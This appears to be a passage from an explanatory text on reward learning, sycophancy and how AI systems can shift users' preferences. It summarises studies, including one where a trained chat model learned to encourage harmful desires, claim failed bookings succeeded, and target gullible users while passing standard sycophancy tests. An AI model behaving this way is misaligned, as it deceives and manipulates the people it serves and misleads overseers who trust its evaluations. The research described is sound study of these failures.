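The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the first reward model, the readers did worse than chance. When it defended a wrong answer, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students tried.

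The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants and unhurried experts.

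### After the rollback

Complaints led OpenAI to correct GPT-4o within days. The correction came from outside the training loop. People had to notice the flattery, decide that it was a fault and restore the old model. Refitting the reward to another batch of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have repeated the same preference for agreement. Complaints help only with faults that users can see, which excludes wrong answers they have accepted.

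OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behavioural faults block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, give testers' impressions more weight, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight, though an assistant may also change what its users want.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward in training GPT-5. On a prepared test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies from the fast model were 69 percent rarer for free users and 75 percent rarer for paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prepared test used the same scoring method as the training. If it did, some of the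 gain on that test might be specific to the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, lists tests for emotional reliance but none specifically for sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the improvement lasted.

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations from March and April 2026 where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, for instance, whether Claude held its position when challenged and whether it praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then wrote synthetic training examples based on the situations where Claude gave in most. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as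 often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

Tests that deliberately pressure models still produce high rates of sycophancy. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that also process images, average rates were around 44 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 40 to 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 to 24 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that a wrong suggestion from the user lowered performance by 7, 11 or 34 percent, depending on how the user presented it, and that models that reasoned better were only slightly more resistant. These figures aren't comparable with one another or with Anthropic's. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and points out that researchers haven't checked whether people perceive the responses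 as sycophantic.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model too negative. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies (needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising). Similarly, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users objected that it was stiff and robotic, according to the data company Surge AI. A model can lower its sycophancy score by criticising good work, so developers who use that score as a reward also need to measure unfair criticism.

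## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because the model changed within days while their own standards stayed the same. If a model slowly changed people's standards, they might never complain. Someone who has come to like flattery gives flattering replies high ratings, and a reward model refitted to those ratings predicts them accurately. The methods described so far mostly treat the true reward as fixed and the reward model as an estimate of it.

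*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what Alice wanted both times and still not know which request to follow.

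### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s, a and s′ are again the state, the action and the next state. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything in the person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside situation. The same event then has several possible rewards, one for each value of θ, so adding up the reward of a whole run requires deciding which θ to use for each step.

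In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob rates being shown them at −100, even for a future in which he believes them. The influenced Bob rates it at +100. Leaving the original Bob alone is worth 0. Here is what happens if the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row:

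| Step | Bob's rating at the time | Running total | Rating by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | −100 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 | −100 |

Influencing Bob earns +100 by the ratings he gives at the time, and leaving him alone earns 0, so a system that maximises those ratings over three steps influences him. The same three steps are worth −300 by his original preferences.

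The exact numbers don't matter much. If the original Bob's rating were −1,000, influence would come out ahead at the twelfth step instead of the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where the person can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough run, however large the initial loss of reward.

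A system can even act against what a person wants both before and after influencing them. In another of their examples, the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate these at 25 and 20. They prefer being left alone by 5 points in both cases, but over three steps, influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for never influencing them. Ordinary comparisons can't determine whether the extra 20 points mean anything, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of a reward.

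### Holding people to what they first wanted

An obvious remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, but this can reinforce preferences the person would otherwise have changed, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A system that learned Bob's reward before he saw any conspiracy theories would not steer him towards them. But if he already believed them when it learned his reward, it would keep showing them to him, and if he began to have doubts it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Trained on that reward, the chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

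Following someone's initial preferences can also lead them into a life they end up disliking. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. His initial preferences favour the assistant doing so. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10.

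Parfit distinguished desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. Bob, however, wants never to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them. Following only a person's current desires ignores earlier wishes of this kind. Parfit also asked whether someone who wanted to be a poet for years but no longer does has any reason to write poems today. It seems odd to say yes, so always following the earlier wish isn't right either.

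### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for whose ratings count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Influences Bob if the run is long enough |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influences Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Locks preferences in, or makes Derek a poet |
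| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't favour improvements beyond that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait and limits what the system can do |
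| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Designers have to pick it, and it can still lead to harmful influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no ninth formula that gets every case right, because cases with the same mathematical structure can call for different answers. In a variant of Bob's case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can't distinguish the two cases. It would also need information about exercise and conspiracy theories, or about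 what makes an influence legitimate.

ParetoUD, the most cautious objective, permits some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the future cook and Taylor the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system is allowed to encourage either career. Such agreement may be rare. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, and expects the objective to recommend it often in practice. The paper concludes that alignment remains underdetermined until somebody makes assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

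### Refitting the reward model follows the person

Existing methods already make such assumptions without stating them. *Constructive Alignment* summarises the argument that inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences revealed in demonstrations, while RLHF favours later judgements. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because annotators judge a response after reading it, by which point it may have flattered or persuaded them. The comparison is approximate, and they list several simplifications behind it.

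New comparisons can correct a reward model because the annotators' standards stay the same while the policy changes. If the standards change too, each refit adjusts the model to the new standards. A reward model could predict Bob's choices perfectly both before and after his conversion while rewarding opposite behaviour in the two rounds, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Carroll and colleagues warn that once Bob's preferences are locked in, he may just ask to stay as he is every time the system retrains.

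Keeping the old comparisons helped in the simulated rounds, but it doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a team has 300 answers from before Bob was influenced and 700 from after. If the reward model has no information about when he gave each answer, it predicts that he prefers conspiracy theories 70 percent of the time, which is just the share of answers the team collected after he was influenced. Repeating some early comparisons in every batch, as Stiennon and colleagues did, could reveal that standards have drifted, but somebody would still have to decide which standard to use. In any repeated loop, the policy affects which responses people compare, but here it also affects their preferences.

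### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when some users reward harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the chat model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons.

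| Setting | What tended to raise ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
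| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the advice setting is much like Bob's case, because there the model raises later ratings by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues themselves call that set-up unrealistic. In the other settings, the model mostly exploits weaknesses that the simulated users had from the start.

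Assuming that everyone who talks about a drug problem rewards a chatbot for encouraging drug use is also unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a small share of such users. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and gave everybody else appropriate advice. This happened even when the hints didn't mention gullibility. The problem would hardly show up in a test that averages over all users.

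Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault. For instance, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

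Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved therapy models' scores on these tests without making the models much less harmful to susceptible users, so a developer who relied on the scores could have concluded that the safeguard worked.

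The experiment had no real users, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The experiment therefore shows what behaviour training can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### Measured changes in real users

Two studies have since measured how people's wants change as they use AI systems. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by shifting its internal activations by different amounts. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", with humour, simulated emotion and shows of interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with these versions every weekday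 for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and their own emotional and social health didn't improve. But they felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the effect on that inclination was too small to distinguish from zero a month later.

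Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to like the AI less while growing more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra such case for every 23 people who used them. They conclude that short-term ratings, the kind that developers typically train on, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

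Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The difference held regardless of their initial preference.

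This gap seems to come mostly from people who talked to a stranger and then liked the idea more, rather than from a pull towards AI, although the questions before and after weren't worded identically. The sizes of the groups imply that about 68 percent of those assigned an AI had wanted one beforehand, as had 62 percent of those assigned a person. A 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI is better evidence of a drift towards AI. Among its 981 participants, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal.

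The two studies show that use changes what real people want, but neither trained a model on its participants' ratings. Williams and colleagues show that training can produce a model that exploits simulated people. It is reasonable to worry that a product retrained on its users' ratings would both change what they want and exploit them, but that is an inference from separate experiments.

### Shorter horizons, later ratings and asking about the change

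Developers could limit how far ahead a system optimises. With a horizon of two steps, Bob's ratings add up to 0, so the system gains nothing by influencing him. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could in turn reward systems for getting users addicted.

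Retraining can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. For example, a recommender might pick one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, while engineers repeatedly release it, record the sessions and refit the predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that a system planning the whole session would have chosen. The behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments needed only one or two turns.

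Waiting before asking for a rating works well when the person learns something relevant in the meantime. A traveller who discovers at the airport that they have no ticket will no longer give the booking assistant a thumbs-up. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that ratings given after a month would also reward simulated friendship less than first impressions do. But if the system has changed the person's standards, a later rating depends more on the changed standards, as with Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories by the end.

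*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal by Klassen and others to judge people's satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of one output at a time. This could detect a system that pleases people early and disappoints them later. In Bob's case, the proposal starts from the same three numbers, −100, +100 and +100, and somebody has to decide how much each should count.

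A more direct approach is to ask people whether they endorse the change itself. A smoker may crave cigarettes and still want to lose the craving, but ratings of individual cigarettes wouldn't show this. Carroll and colleagues, whose framework lets people express such wishes only indirectly, suggest letting the reward function also rate changes from one cognitive state to another. The original Bob could then reject his conversion before it happened.

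It still matters when the system asks for approval. If it asks only beforehand, tired Diana may turn down a nudge she would later be grateful for. If it asks only afterwards, Bob has already been influenced and says yes. Requiring approval both before and after would protect Bob and let the smoker quit, but like ParetoUD it would rule out many changes that people come to value only after making them.

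Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They suggest reconsidering whether to build a system if nothing it could do would be acceptable to all of a person's different selves.
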